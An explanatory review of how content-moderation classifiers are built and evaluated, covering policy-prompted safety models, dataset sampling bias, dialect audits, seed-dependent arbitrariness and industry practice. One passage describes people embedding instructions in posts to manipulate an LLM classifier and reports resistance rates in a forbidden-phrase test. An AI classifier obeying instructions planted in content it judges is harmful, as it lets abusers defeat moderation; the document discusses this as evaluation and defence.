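OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives results on three test sets. In the first, the model received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted a text as correctly classified only if the model labelled it correctly under every policy. The other two are a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022 and ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot.

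| Model | All policies correct | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column are low partly because the test is strict. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, but if there were five and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean that the model was right about 86% of the time on each policy. The figure for gpt-oss-120b would be 80%. Under these assumptions, the extra training would have improved accuracy by about 6 percentage points per policy, much less than the 14-point gap in the table.

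OpenAI does not explain who produced the correct labels for this test or what instructions they followed. For ToxicChat, it adapted a short prompt from its own policies and compared the answers with the benchmark's existing labels. Some of the apparent errors may therefore come from differences between OpenAI's definition of toxicity and the benchmark's.

*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends OpenAI's model for developers who lack enough examples to train a good classifier, or who care more about explainable labels than about speed. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the model, and suggests that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks.

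The other limitation is that reasoning about every post takes time and computing power, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner will assess. If the first classifier sends 90% of violating posts to the second model, and the second model catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%. This arrangement also reduces the benefit of an editable policy. If the site extends its policy to a kind of abuse that the first classifier wasn't trained to recognise, many of these posts won't reach the model that has the new policy.

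The written reasoning is not a reliable record of how the model applied the policy. OpenAI did not train the models to produce accurate reasoning, and warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy.

People might also try to manipulate the classifier by putting instructions in their posts. OpenAI ran a related chat test in which a user tried to make the model output a forbidden phrase. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the gpt-oss model it was built from. OpenAI could not explain the decline. It does not recommend using the models for chat, and the test is only indirect evidence of how they would handle a manipulative post.

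### Changes in meaning and changes in wording

A model that follows its policy should change its answers when the policy's meaning changes, and keep them when only the wording does. Ordinary accuracy can hide a failure to respond to a change in meaning. Suppose 1,000 posts have correct labels under both an old policy and a revised one, and the labels differ for 100 posts. A model that applied the old policy perfectly in both tests would be right in 1,900 of 2,000 cases, or 95%, without applying any of the revision.

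When *CoPE* appeared in December 2025, its team knew of no well-defined measure of steerability, which is how well a model follows changes in its policy. Researchers have since proposed some. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) introduced a benchmark that shows a model the same image under different policies and scores it on cases where the correct decision changes. Part of the benchmark uses policy definitions that were held back from training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures the share of *N* items for which the label changes between policies *s* and *s*′:

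Steer = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**{*f*(*x*ᵢ | *s*′) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ | *s*)}.

Here *f*(*x* | *s*) is the model's label for item *x* under policy *s*, and **1** equals 1 for each item whose label changes and 0 otherwise. In the harassment example, the broad exemption should change two of the three labels, and the narrow exemption should change one. The rate does not measure whether the right labels changed, so the researchers also measure performance under each policy.

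They suspect that safety training makes some models hard to steer. Suppose training leads a model to favour "unsafe" over "safe" by 1,000 to 1 for sexual content, and a policy that permits such content shifts the odds towards "safe" by a factor of 100. The model would still favour "unsafe" by 10 to 1. Models should be easier to steer on borderline content, where the original odds are closer to even.

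Palla and colleagues tested the opposite problem, rewording a policy without changing its meaning. They worked with moderators from a large music platform to label 2,115 user requests for playlists, and reported results for six categories, including hate, self-harm and "not violating". They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of the same policy text and ran each version five times.

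Classification was most accurate with the version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy version. The format in which the policy was inserted, such as plain text or JSON (a data format used by programmers), also affected accuracy. Layout affects human labellers too, as Kern and colleagues found with their forms.

A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version had almost identical overall accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%). Yet the model answered some requests differently depending on the version, and accuracy varied by category. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would think the versions interchangeable, although its choice between them would affect whose requests were blocked.

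Palla and colleagues found that adding more facts and examples to the policy, unlike adding words alone, raised average accuracy, though some categories benefited more than others. They tested only one model and did not use the platform's production system, so the size of these effects may not carry over to newer models.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested models that judge whether content is safe. The models responded strongly, and in the expected direction, when the policy became stricter or more lenient. But rewording the policy without changing its meaning also changed some of their verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording under one policy and the most affected under another, so a team can't rely on a general ranking of models and needs to test rewordings of the policy it will use.

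### Users who write their own classifiers

If editing a policy changes the classifier, people who can't program should be able to build one. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) asked 37 non-programmers, mostly undergraduates at two American universities, to filter YouTube comments about gun control by their own preferences. Each person first labelled 100 comments as a test set. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order. One learned from comments they labelled, one applied keyword rules they wrote, and one passed their written instructions to GPT-4.

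The table shows the average differences in the final scores, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labelling | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5* | +14.1* |
| Prompts minus rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2* | +10.5* |
| Rules minus labelling | −0.4 | +9.7* | −2.7 | +3.6 |

Participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100 test comments on average, so prompts, with their higher recall, caught about seven more of these comments than labelling did and eight more than rules. Accuracy was practically the same for all three systems, so whether there is a clear winner again depends on the metric.

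Prompting was also quick. On average, people reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, but then made little progress. Several found that the model's classifications did not match what they meant by a word. One struggled to make it separate mild insults from serious attacks, and another could not get it to distinguish threats from other uses of "shoot" or "kill". One person pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the model still let it through. Some people went back to listing forbidden words or adding more examples, in effect writing rules or labelling comments inside the prompt.

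The experiment compared complete systems, not just ways of giving instructions. The labelling system used a simple statistical classifier on top of a language model's representation of each comment, while the prompts went to a far more capable model. Participants also couldn't label tens of thousands of comments in 15 minutes, so the results are compatible with OpenAI's finding that large labelled datasets still have an advantage. Wang and colleagues found no significant preference among the systems when participants ranked them for everyday use. People with clear, general preferences found prompts easiest, but those who could identify unwanted comments only by seeing them found labelling easier.

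*Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025) is designed to help users improve a prompt after the first draft. It divides the prompt into a description, a list of what to catch and a list of what to leave alone. It asks the user to label comments on which the model gives inconsistent answers, groups the model's mistakes by likely cause, and suggests edits. The user decides which mistakes matter most and which edits to accept.

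Sixteen people compared three rounds of this process with three rounds of fully automatic revision. All 16 preferred Promptimizer, and on average they found its revisions easier to understand. They also thought it had improved their filters more, but the two methods' test scores after revision differed by no more than 1.5 percentage points on any measure.

The published scores for this experiment appear to be mislabelled. Promptimizer's average scores after revision are listed as 0.717 for precision, 0.599 for recall and 0.756 for F1, but average F1 can't exceed the midpoint between average precision and average recall, which is 0.658. The numbers would make sense if the column headings were in the wrong order. The conclusion that the two methods performed about equally well still holds, because their scores were close in every column.

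In a separate three-week trial, 10 YouTube creators used a tool based on Promptimizer to sort comments on their videos. All of them made filters, and six either kept using the tool or wanted to. The trial had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the tool worked better than another method.

### What the policy text leaves out

A policy in a prompt is easier to inspect than thousands of labels. Anyone who has the text can see that the site exempts quoted abuse. With a trained classifier, they would need the labelling guidelines or would have to infer the rule by submitting test posts. Publishing the prompt makes part of the human choice visible. However, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) note in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that some moderators may keep their instructions private to make them harder to evade.

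Even a published prompt leaves much of the concept to the model. If the policy is simply "Remove hateful posts", most of the definition comes from how the model learned to use the word "hateful". One of the participants who struggled with prompts asked what the model had "previously been trained on". A longer definition reduces this dependence, but its own words, such as "insult" and "threat", also need interpretation. A team that switches models may therefore change the concept without editing the policy.

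The model also follows instructions other than the site's prompt. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack", in which the model's developer can set instructions that should take priority if they conflict with the site's. The site may not be able to read these instructions. Because of this and other weaknesses, they argue that models should only assist people's moderation decisions, and that users should be able to contest the results. Their position paper does not measure how often the developer's and site's instructions conflict.

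A team also has to decide how to question the model and how to turn its scores into a label, which the policy doesn't specify. To test a safety model called Shieldstral on Bluesky's policy, Majumdar and colleagues gave it the full policy ten times for each post, asking about a different type of harm each time. If no score reached 0.5, they treated the post as safe. Otherwise, they used the label with the highest score. Another team could ask a single question or set a different threshold for threats than for spam.

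The team also needs a labelled test set to check whether the model applies the policy correctly, and it has to choose the posts and labellers, as it would for a trained classifier. If the test set contains no quoted abuse, the team can't use it to check whether the new exemption works.

When something goes wrong, it may be unclear whether the fault lies in the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", which records each change to the prompt, the reason for it and the resulting decisions. To reconstruct a decision, an overseer would also need to know the model version and any threshold used, since changing either could alter the outcome even if the prompt stayed the same.

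Palla and colleagues also worry that teams will start to write the policies that models handle best. CoPE's development shows how this can happen. Its team revised each policy until SafetyKit labelled posts consistently, and avoided rules that depended on an author's intentions. This made sense because ambiguous policies would have spoiled the training. But a moderation team that followed the same approach might choose the broad exemption for quoted abuse over the narrow one, and people could then keep insulting others in quotation marks.

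## Assembling the training data: audits and retraining studies

Whether a team trains its own classifier or puts its policy in a prompt, somebody has to choose which posts the labellers see. Researchers have studied the effects of that choice by auditing datasets and by retraining classifiers on altered data.

### Finding enough violations

Violations were rare in the random Bluesky sample described earlier, and *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. To collect 1,000 abusive tweets by random sampling, a team would have to label about 33,000 tweets at the higher rate and a million at the lower one. Teams therefore search for posts that are likely to be violations, and each search method finds some kinds of violation more easily than others.

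| Method | How it works | What the collection over-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Labellers get posts drawn at random | Nothing, but they find few violations |
| Keyword search | Labellers get posts that contain listed words | Abuse that uses those words, and the topics the words belong to |
| User reports | Labellers get reported posts, or other posts by people whom users reported | Abuse seen by people who are willing to report it, and harmless posts that annoy them |
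| Pooling | Existing classifiers score a random sample, and labellers get posts with high scores | Abuse that resembles older datasets |
| Active learning | A model picks the next posts to label and learns from the answers | Posts the model is unsure of, or posts like the violations it already knows |
| Generated examples | People or language models write posts for the purpose | Whatever the writers thought of, including wording meant to fool current classifiers |

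Many datasets mix these methods. Wiegand and colleagues describe a Jigsaw competition dataset that combines a random sample of Wikipedia comments with comments by users blocked after reports of personal attacks.

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried to measure what keyword searches miss. For each dataset they calculated

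Relative coverage = hateful posts without a listed word / hateful posts with a listed word.

Relative coverage is zero for a dataset that contains only posts with listed words. It was 10.4% for a Twitter dataset that combined a random sample with a keyword search. Rahman and colleagues built their own dataset by pooling. They trained five kinds of classifier on five older datasets, ran the models on a large random sample of tweets, and drew 4,999 tweets from those that at least one model had scored highly. About 14% were hateful, and relative coverage was 14.6%, so roughly one hateful tweet in eight contained no listed word. The true share of hateful tweets on Twitter with no listed word may well be higher, because at least four of the five older datasets came from keyword searches and the models probably overlooked other kinds of abuse.

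A BERT-based classifier trained on part of the new dataset found 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained listed words, but only 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise estimate, but a model that relies on hateful words would produce this pattern.

Rahman and colleagues also simulated active learning, which OpenAI has used for its own moderation model. The usual version selects the post the model is currently least certain about, the one whose estimated probability of being hateful is closest to 0.5. Another version selects the post with the highest estimated probability, and it found hateful tweets faster. Starting from ten labelled tweets, active learning found 80% of the hateful tweets by the time labellers would have gone through half the collection, compared with about 50% for random selection.

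The simulation used the pooled tweets, where hate speech was already much more common than on Twitter. Rahman and colleagues also report an F1 of at least 0.9 at the halfway point, but they counted the human labels for the first half as correct answers. The score therefore covers human labels and classifier predictions together, and a classifier working alone on new tweets would probably score lower.

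### When football passes for abuse

Wiegand and colleagues trained the same simple classifier on each of six public datasets. Three of the datasets started from random samples, to which their creators added likely violations, and the other three came from searches for particular words or topics. In the search-based datasets, a smaller share of the abusive posts contained openly abusive words (33% to 51%, compared with 65% to 77%), so the classifier should have scored lower on them. It did on two, with F1 scores of 71.8 and 70.4 out of 100 (averaged over abusive and harmless posts), but it reached 80.5 on the third, a Twitter dataset that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016.

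Waseem and Hovy searched for racism and sexism with 17 terms, which brought in many tweets, most of them sexist, about whether women should commentate on football. The words most strongly associated with abuse in their dataset included "commentator", "football" and "announcer", whereas in a nearly random Twitter sample almost all of the top ten were swear words or slurs.

To see what the classifier had learned, Wiegand and colleagues ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged about 350 of them (70%). The researchers read all 500 and found that at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of the flags were wrong.

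A similar problem arose because a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could score well by recognising how these people wrote or what they wrote about. Some researchers had reported better results after giving their classifiers information about the author, but they had tested those classifiers only on this dataset.

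An ordinary test does not reveal such shortcuts, because the test tweets come from the same collection as the training tweets. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words, such as "football", from the data and retrained the classifier, F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. The original classifier's F1 on the other five datasets was between 53.0 and 61.7. Classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments and on the nearly random Twitter sample scored about 85 on each other's data.

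Some of the drop on other datasets may come from differences in how they define abuse. Waseem and Hovy labelled only racism and sexism, so a classifier follows their labels when it does not flag an ordinary insult that another dataset would count as abuse. The datasets also come from different sites, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of sampling. The football test avoids both problems because it used only tweets and the researchers checked them for abuse of any kind.

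Dataset creators can limit the number of posts per author and add random posts that contain the suspicious words. Abuse without abusive words remains difficult to detect. In *Implicitly abusive language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue that existing datasets make such abuse hard for classifiers to learn, and they propose studying its subtypes separately.

### Dialect audits and filters for "quality"

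Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether classifiers flag some people's tweets more often than others'. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including Waseem and Hovy's, one that Davidson had helped to create in 2017, and others from teams led by Golbeck and Founta. They then ran the classifiers on two collections of tweets, 1.1 million by users whose language resembled that of mostly Black neighbourhoods in the United States and 14.5 million by users whose language resembled that of mostly white ones.

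| Training dataset | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Davidson and others | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson and others | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and others | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta and others | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

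The racism label in Waseem and Hovy's dataset was the only one that the classifier gave more often to white-aligned tweets (0.3%) than to Black-aligned tweets (0.1%).

Nobody had labelled the tweets in these two collections, so the table shows how often tweets were flagged, not how often the flags were wrong. The two groups might differ in how often they post abuse. If they differed in hate speech, Davidson and colleagues expected white users to post more of it, since white people often direct racist abuse at African Americans. They also ran comparisons limited to tweets that contained the same word, such as a variant of a racial slur that Black people often use casually. The gaps mostly shrank but did not disappear. The error rates that Sap and colleagues measured for African American English are consistent with these results, although they relied on labels from one of the datasets suspected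 of bias.

An audit of this kind can show that a classifier trained on certain data treats two groups differently, but not why. Borkan and colleagues, in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias*, list several possible sources of bias, including who uses the site, what the labellers believe and how the developers chose items to label. Any of these could produce the gaps in the table, and each requires a different fix. Davidson and colleagues thought the problem lay in the data rather than the type of classifier, but they did not change the data to test this.

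*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) examined a filter of the kind that developers use to select web pages for training language models. The filter had learned, without labellers, to recognise text that resembled chosen sources. Resemblance served as a proxy for quality, so the choice of sources determined whose writing passed as good.

### Changing the data and training again

To find out whether the data cause an error, researchers can alter the data, keep everything else the same and train a new model. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, did this with the early Jigsaw models that had scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. The models had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the researchers' test set, which came from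 the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, then

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%.

A model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would therefore have been right more than half the time. The same calculation gives about 38% for "homosexual" and 11% for "black".

Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected words until the share of toxic examples for each word matched the share in the whole dataset. On the rounded figures above, "gay" alone needed about 3,200 additions. They also matched the lengths of the texts, because toxic comments tend to be short and a model can learn to associate short text with toxicity. The additions came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed to be harmless, so they did not have to label them all. Labellers checked 1,000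 of the additions and judged 99.5% harmless.

The repaired model learned from 4,620 additional texts. A control model learned from an equal number of added passages, chosen at random from Wikipedia articles. Comparing the two models helps show whether an improvement came simply from having more data.

| | Original | Random additions | Targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
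| AUC on template sentences about identities | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Total gap in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Total gap in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

Each gap in the table is a total, across the identity words, of the differences between each word's error rate and the overall rate. No difference can exceed 1 and there were about 50 words, so the total for one model could not exceed about 50. The published totals are higher, so they must also include all ten versions of each model that the researchers trained. On that reading, the average difference in false positive rates fell from about 15 percentage points to under 11.

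The control makes this good evidence that the mix of examples affects false alarms, but it does not prove that the mix was the only cause. A large gap remained after the targeted additions, which might also have compensated for labellers who were too quick to call comments about gay people toxic. The template sentences were simpler than real comments. Borkan and colleagues later found that the same approach produced a smaller improvement on real comments.

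### Testing a model against its dataset's definition

Dixon and colleagues knew which failure they were looking for. Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) offer a more general procedure in *DefVerify*. They break the definition of hate speech published by a dataset's creators into parts, using the criteria described earlier, such as which groups count as targets and whether dominant groups are among them. They then train models on the dataset, test them on each part, and search the training data for possible causes of any failure.

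Khurana and colleagues took their test sentences from HateCheck, a set of 2,968 short and deliberately clear examples. They added sentences about men and white people, and sentences that are offensive but not hate speech. Because the examples are so easy, the researchers expected accuracy of at least about 80% on anything a definition covers.

Models trained on five of the six datasets fell short on several parts of their definitions. The table lists three of the failures that the researchers traced to the data. One comes from the sixth and most successful dataset, whose creators had people write posts to challenge a classifier.

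| Dataset | Published definition | What the trained models did | What the training data contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Covers racism and sexism | Did badly on both | Only 64 tweets with "black", 11 of them labelled racist |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Covers attacks on dominant groups | Missed attacks on men | 528 posts mentioning men, 120 of them labelled hateful, with inconsistent labels for similar insults |
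| Dynamically Generated Hate Speech | Excludes attacks on dominant groups | Flagged attacks on white people | 1,140 posts with "white", 746 of them labelled hateful |

Many of the posts containing "white" in the last dataset express white supremacy. The model may have learned to associate the word with hate, much as Jigsaw's model did with "gay". Khurana and colleagues call their search for causes a first step, since counting words does not reveal what a model relies on.

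Three of the datasets had a separate category for offensive or abusive posts that were not hate speech. When the researchers removed that category and retrained the models, the models recognised more of the hateful test sentences. Part of the failure therefore came from how the datasets divided up bad behaviour, since a hateful post that a model labels "offensive" counts as a miss on a test for hate speech.

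Models did not generalise better between datasets with similar definitions. Those trained on the Dynamically Generated dataset did best, recognising 90% and 95% of the hateful posts in two other datasets. However, Khurana and colleagues scored only the hateful posts in this comparison, so a model that flagged nearly everything would also have done well.

They did not test large language models that work from instructions and examples in a prompt, partly because outsiders often do not know what data those models were trained on. A developer can still run the test sentences on such a model, but cannot search its training data for the cause of a failure.

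### Ready-made classifiers

Many developers download a classifier instead of collecting data, so they adopt someone else's concept, labels and sampling, often without seeing the labelling instructions. Of the six datasets in *DefVerify*, only one had published guidelines that the researchers could use.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) tested eight toxicity classifiers, each downloaded more than 3,000 times from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. One had been fine-tuned on the ToxiGen dataset and classified 83.4% of ToxiGen's test items correctly. The other seven scored between 56.2% and 66.9%. On the Dynamically Generated dataset, all eight scored between 52.9% and 58.1%. About 54% of that dataset is hate speech, so labelling every item hateful would have been about as accurate as most of the classifiers.

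The test was harsh because the datasets contain posts chosen or written to be difficult, and some of the classifiers may have been looking for a broader kind of toxicity than the test labels recorded. Still, a developer could have learned little from the ToxiGen classifier's 83.4% about how it performs elsewhere. Testing it on a labelled sample from the developer's own site is a better guide.

### The same data with a different random seed

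Gomez and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much a classifier's decisions depend on chance. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, and nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. In their experiment, the seed set the starting weights of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples.

They took the language model behind the ToxiGen classifier and fine-tuned it 40 times on the same data, changing only the seed. To compare models of similar quality, they kept a version only if

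its training error ≤ (1 + ε) × the training error of the downloaded classifier,

with ε = 0.016. If the downloaded classifier was wrong on 10% of the training items, for example, a version could be wrong on at most 10.16%. Thirty-five versions passed. The researchers repeated the experiment with another model and Jigsaw's data, and kept 16 of 20 versions. They ran all of these on test items from four datasets.

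| | ToxiGen data, 35 versions | Jigsaw data, 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average share of pairs of versions that disagreed on an item | 8.3% | 6.9% |

Gomez and colleagues call the figure in the top row "arbitrariness". It tends to rise with the number of versions, because an item counts if even one version classifies it differently from the rest. The 35 versions trained on ToxiGen would therefore probably have a higher figure than the 16 trained on Jigsaw's data even if they were equally consistent. The figure in the bottom row does not tend to rise with the number of versions, and it is more useful to a team about to retrain. It means a new seed would change about 7% or 8% of the decisions on items like these.

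The two rows together also show how lopsided the disagreements were. If *k* of *M* versions flag an item, the share of pairs that disagree is

2*k*(*M* − *k*) / [*M*(*M* − 1)].

On the items where the ToxiGen versions disagreed, an average of 24% of pairs of versions gave different labels (8.3 / 34.2). A split of 5 versions against 30 gives 25%, so on a typical disputed item about six in seven versions agreed. That is far from the even odds implied by Gomez and colleagues, who compare the classifier to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases.

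Chance affected decisions about some groups more than others. Among the ToxiGen versions, about 35% of items attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting decisions, compared with about 30% of items attacking women or men. Among the Jigsaw versions, the rate for racist items was more than twice that for items attacking women or men. Gomez and colleagues regard any such difference as discrimination. The items about one group may have been harder to classify, but people in that group would still get less predictable decisions.

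Gomez and colleagues also argue that chance decisions conflict with international human rights law, under which restrictions on speech should follow from rules. A user whose post is removed cannot find out that a model trained with another seed would have left it up, since even a close inspection of the deployed model would not reveal this. Human moderation arguably involves luck too, because a borderline post may get a strict or a lenient moderator, but human disagreement cannot account for all the disagreement between versions of the model. They found that the versions disagreed more on items that had divided human labellers, but also disagreed on some items about which the labellers had been unanimous.

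A site can reduce the role of chance by training several versions and taking a majority vote. If each version has an 86% chance of flagging a particular post, a single version leaves the post up 14% of the time, and a majority of five independent versions leaves it up about 2% of the time. Voting does not help when each version is equally likely to flag a post or leave it up, and it cannot correct a mistake that most versions share, such as treating football as a sign of abuse.

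The seed also complicates experiments on training data. Suppose a team removes all user-reported posts from its training set, trains one new model and finds that 8% of decisions have changed. A new seed alone might have changed as many. To isolate the effect of the reported posts, the team has to train several models with them and several without, varying the seed, and check whether decisions differ more between the two groups than within each group. Dixon and colleagues trained every model ten times for this reason, and Khurana and colleagues used five seeds per dataset.

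## What developers report about classifiers in use

Researchers built most of the classifiers described so far for experiments. A few companies have published accounts of classifiers they run on live content. These accounts include details that outsiders can't easily collect, such as how rare violations are in real traffic and how long it takes to train a labeller. But each company decided what to publish and took its own measurements.

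### OpenAI's search for rare violations

OpenAI runs a moderation service that scores text for harmful content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the version OpenAI built in 2022. The classifier covers sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also gives separate scores for sexual content involving minors, hateful content with threats or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence.

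OpenAI's categories have exclusions. Quoting hate speech to comment on it, for example, does not count as hateful content. The definition of harassment is looser and includes content that may be used to "torment or annoy individuals in real life", whereas Reddit's rule does not count merely annoying someone as harassment. When the paper appeared, OpenAI was still improving the harassment category and had not released it.

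Violations were rare in a sample of users' prompts, with 0.04% involving self-harm and 0.017% containing hateful threats. At the second rate, labellers would have to read about 5,900 prompts to find one example. OpenAI therefore used active learning. In each round, the current classifier scored a large random batch of production traffic. The team then picked some texts for labelling at random, some because they had high scores, and some because their scores were close to 0.5.

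Markov and colleagues measured the benefit of active learning by training two classifiers that started from the same 6,000 public examples. In each of three rounds, they added about 2,000 newly labelled production texts, chosen by active learning for one classifier and at random for the other.

| Category | Share of random picks | Share of active learning picks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |
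| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 12 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |

The largest ratio is based on very few examples. If the percentages describe the roughly 6,000 texts chosen by each method, random selection found two hateful threats and active learning found about 40.

Markov and colleagues report that active learning also improved the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), by up to ten times in rare categories. AUPRC is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A classifier that scores texts at random has an AUPRC about equal to the category's base rate, so the AUPRC for a rare category can rise tenfold and still be low.

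Labelled text from OpenAI's own traffic greatly improved its classifier. A version trained on about 90,000 public examples had an AUPRC of 0.42 for hateful content and 0.06 for self-harm when tested on production traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised these figures to 0.55 and 0.09. Then adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised them to 0.84 and 0.62.

OpenAI's auditors checked the labels regularly. Simple agreement between labellers and auditors was uninformative because nearly all texts were harmless. For each category, the auditors instead reviewed ten texts that labellers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier rated as more likely than not to be undesired. They calculated the labellers' F1, treating their own answers as correct. Auditors can find violations that labellers missed this way, but only if the classifier flagged them.

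The team also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. When a model's score didn't match the label, the team flagged the text. If auditors found that more than 30% of a sample of flagged texts had the wrong label, labellers went through all the flagged texts again.

Some errors came from the mix of training examples. An early version confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with social groups or objects, such as a black blanket, so that the model had to consider the insult and the target together. Another version gave high hate scores to text containing a hash sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. This resembles the football problem that Wiegand and colleagues found. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the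 word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score after these repairs.

More data did not always improve the classifier, which got worse when the team generated twice as many examples as it already had and labelled them according to what the prompts had requested.

Markov and colleagues also warn that unweighted majority votes can mute the opinions of marginalised groups. They consider this especially harmful when the resulting classifier makes decisions about those groups. Their quality checks do not address the problem, because the audit counts a labeller from a targeted group as wrong if they disagree with an auditor about what is hateful.

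### Facebook's estimates of strictness

*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook examined whether its systems treated groups of users fairly. It separates decisions into three levels. At the product level, a company decides what the system is for and how to weigh the interests of people who post against those of people who read. At the policy level, the company turns those aims into rules, for instance by defining harassment and deciding which groups need protection. At the implementation level, it checks whether labellers and classifiers carry out the rules as intended.

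The levels help a company send a problem to the right people. If a harassment rule doesn't cover a kind of abuse that mainly affects one group, engineers can't fix the gap by making the classifier match the rule more closely.

The team examines a classifier's implementation using "prevalence at the threshold", the share of posts scoring right at the threshold that really are violations. It does not measure how often users see violations. Suppose a site removes posts that score above 0.8, and that among posts scoring close to 0.8, 75% of group A's are violations, compared with 50% of group B's. The site is then removing group B's posts on weaker evidence. By the cost rule described earlier, it is acting as if a wrongful removal were three times as bad as a miss for group A, but only equally bad for group B.

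Few posts score exactly 0.8, so the team looks at a range of scores around the threshold. Because lower scores are more common, a plain average over the range would be too low. The team instead fits a line to the posts, giving the most weight to those with scores closest to 0.8, and uses the line's value at the threshold.

Bakalar and colleagues prefer this measure to comparing error rates, which depend partly on easy cases. A group that posts "Happy birthday!" more often will have a lower false positive rate, even if the site treats every group's borderline posts the same way. Abusers could also exploit a rule that required equal false negative rates. They could flood the site with obvious harassment, which the classifier would catch, to lower their group's false negative rate. The site would then have to be more lenient with the group's other posts to make the rates equal again.

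Labellers answer only yes or no, so their answers don't directly show how close a decision was. The team estimates this using signal detection theory, a psychological model of decision making. In this model, each post gives the labeller an impression of how strong the evidence of a violation is, and the labeller reports a violation if the impression exceeds a personal cut-off *t*. Impressions of harmless posts follow a standard normal distribution. Impressions of violating posts follow the same curve shifted upwards by *d*′, so a larger *d*′ means the two kinds of post are easier to tell apart.

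Experts in the policy label some of the same posts. Treating their answers as correct gives the share of harmless posts that labellers wrongly mark as violations (FPR) and the share of violations they miss (FNR). Then

*t* = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) and *d*′ = *t* − Φ⁻¹(FNR),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If *b* is the share of posts that are violations, labellers start reporting a post when its probability of being a violation reaches

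1 / (1 + [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × exp(−*td*′ + *d*′² / 2)).

The table applies these formulas to invented figures for posts by three groups.

| Group | Share of posts that are violations | Harmless posts marked as violations | Violations missed | Probability at which labellers report a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 30% | 27% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 20% | 41% |

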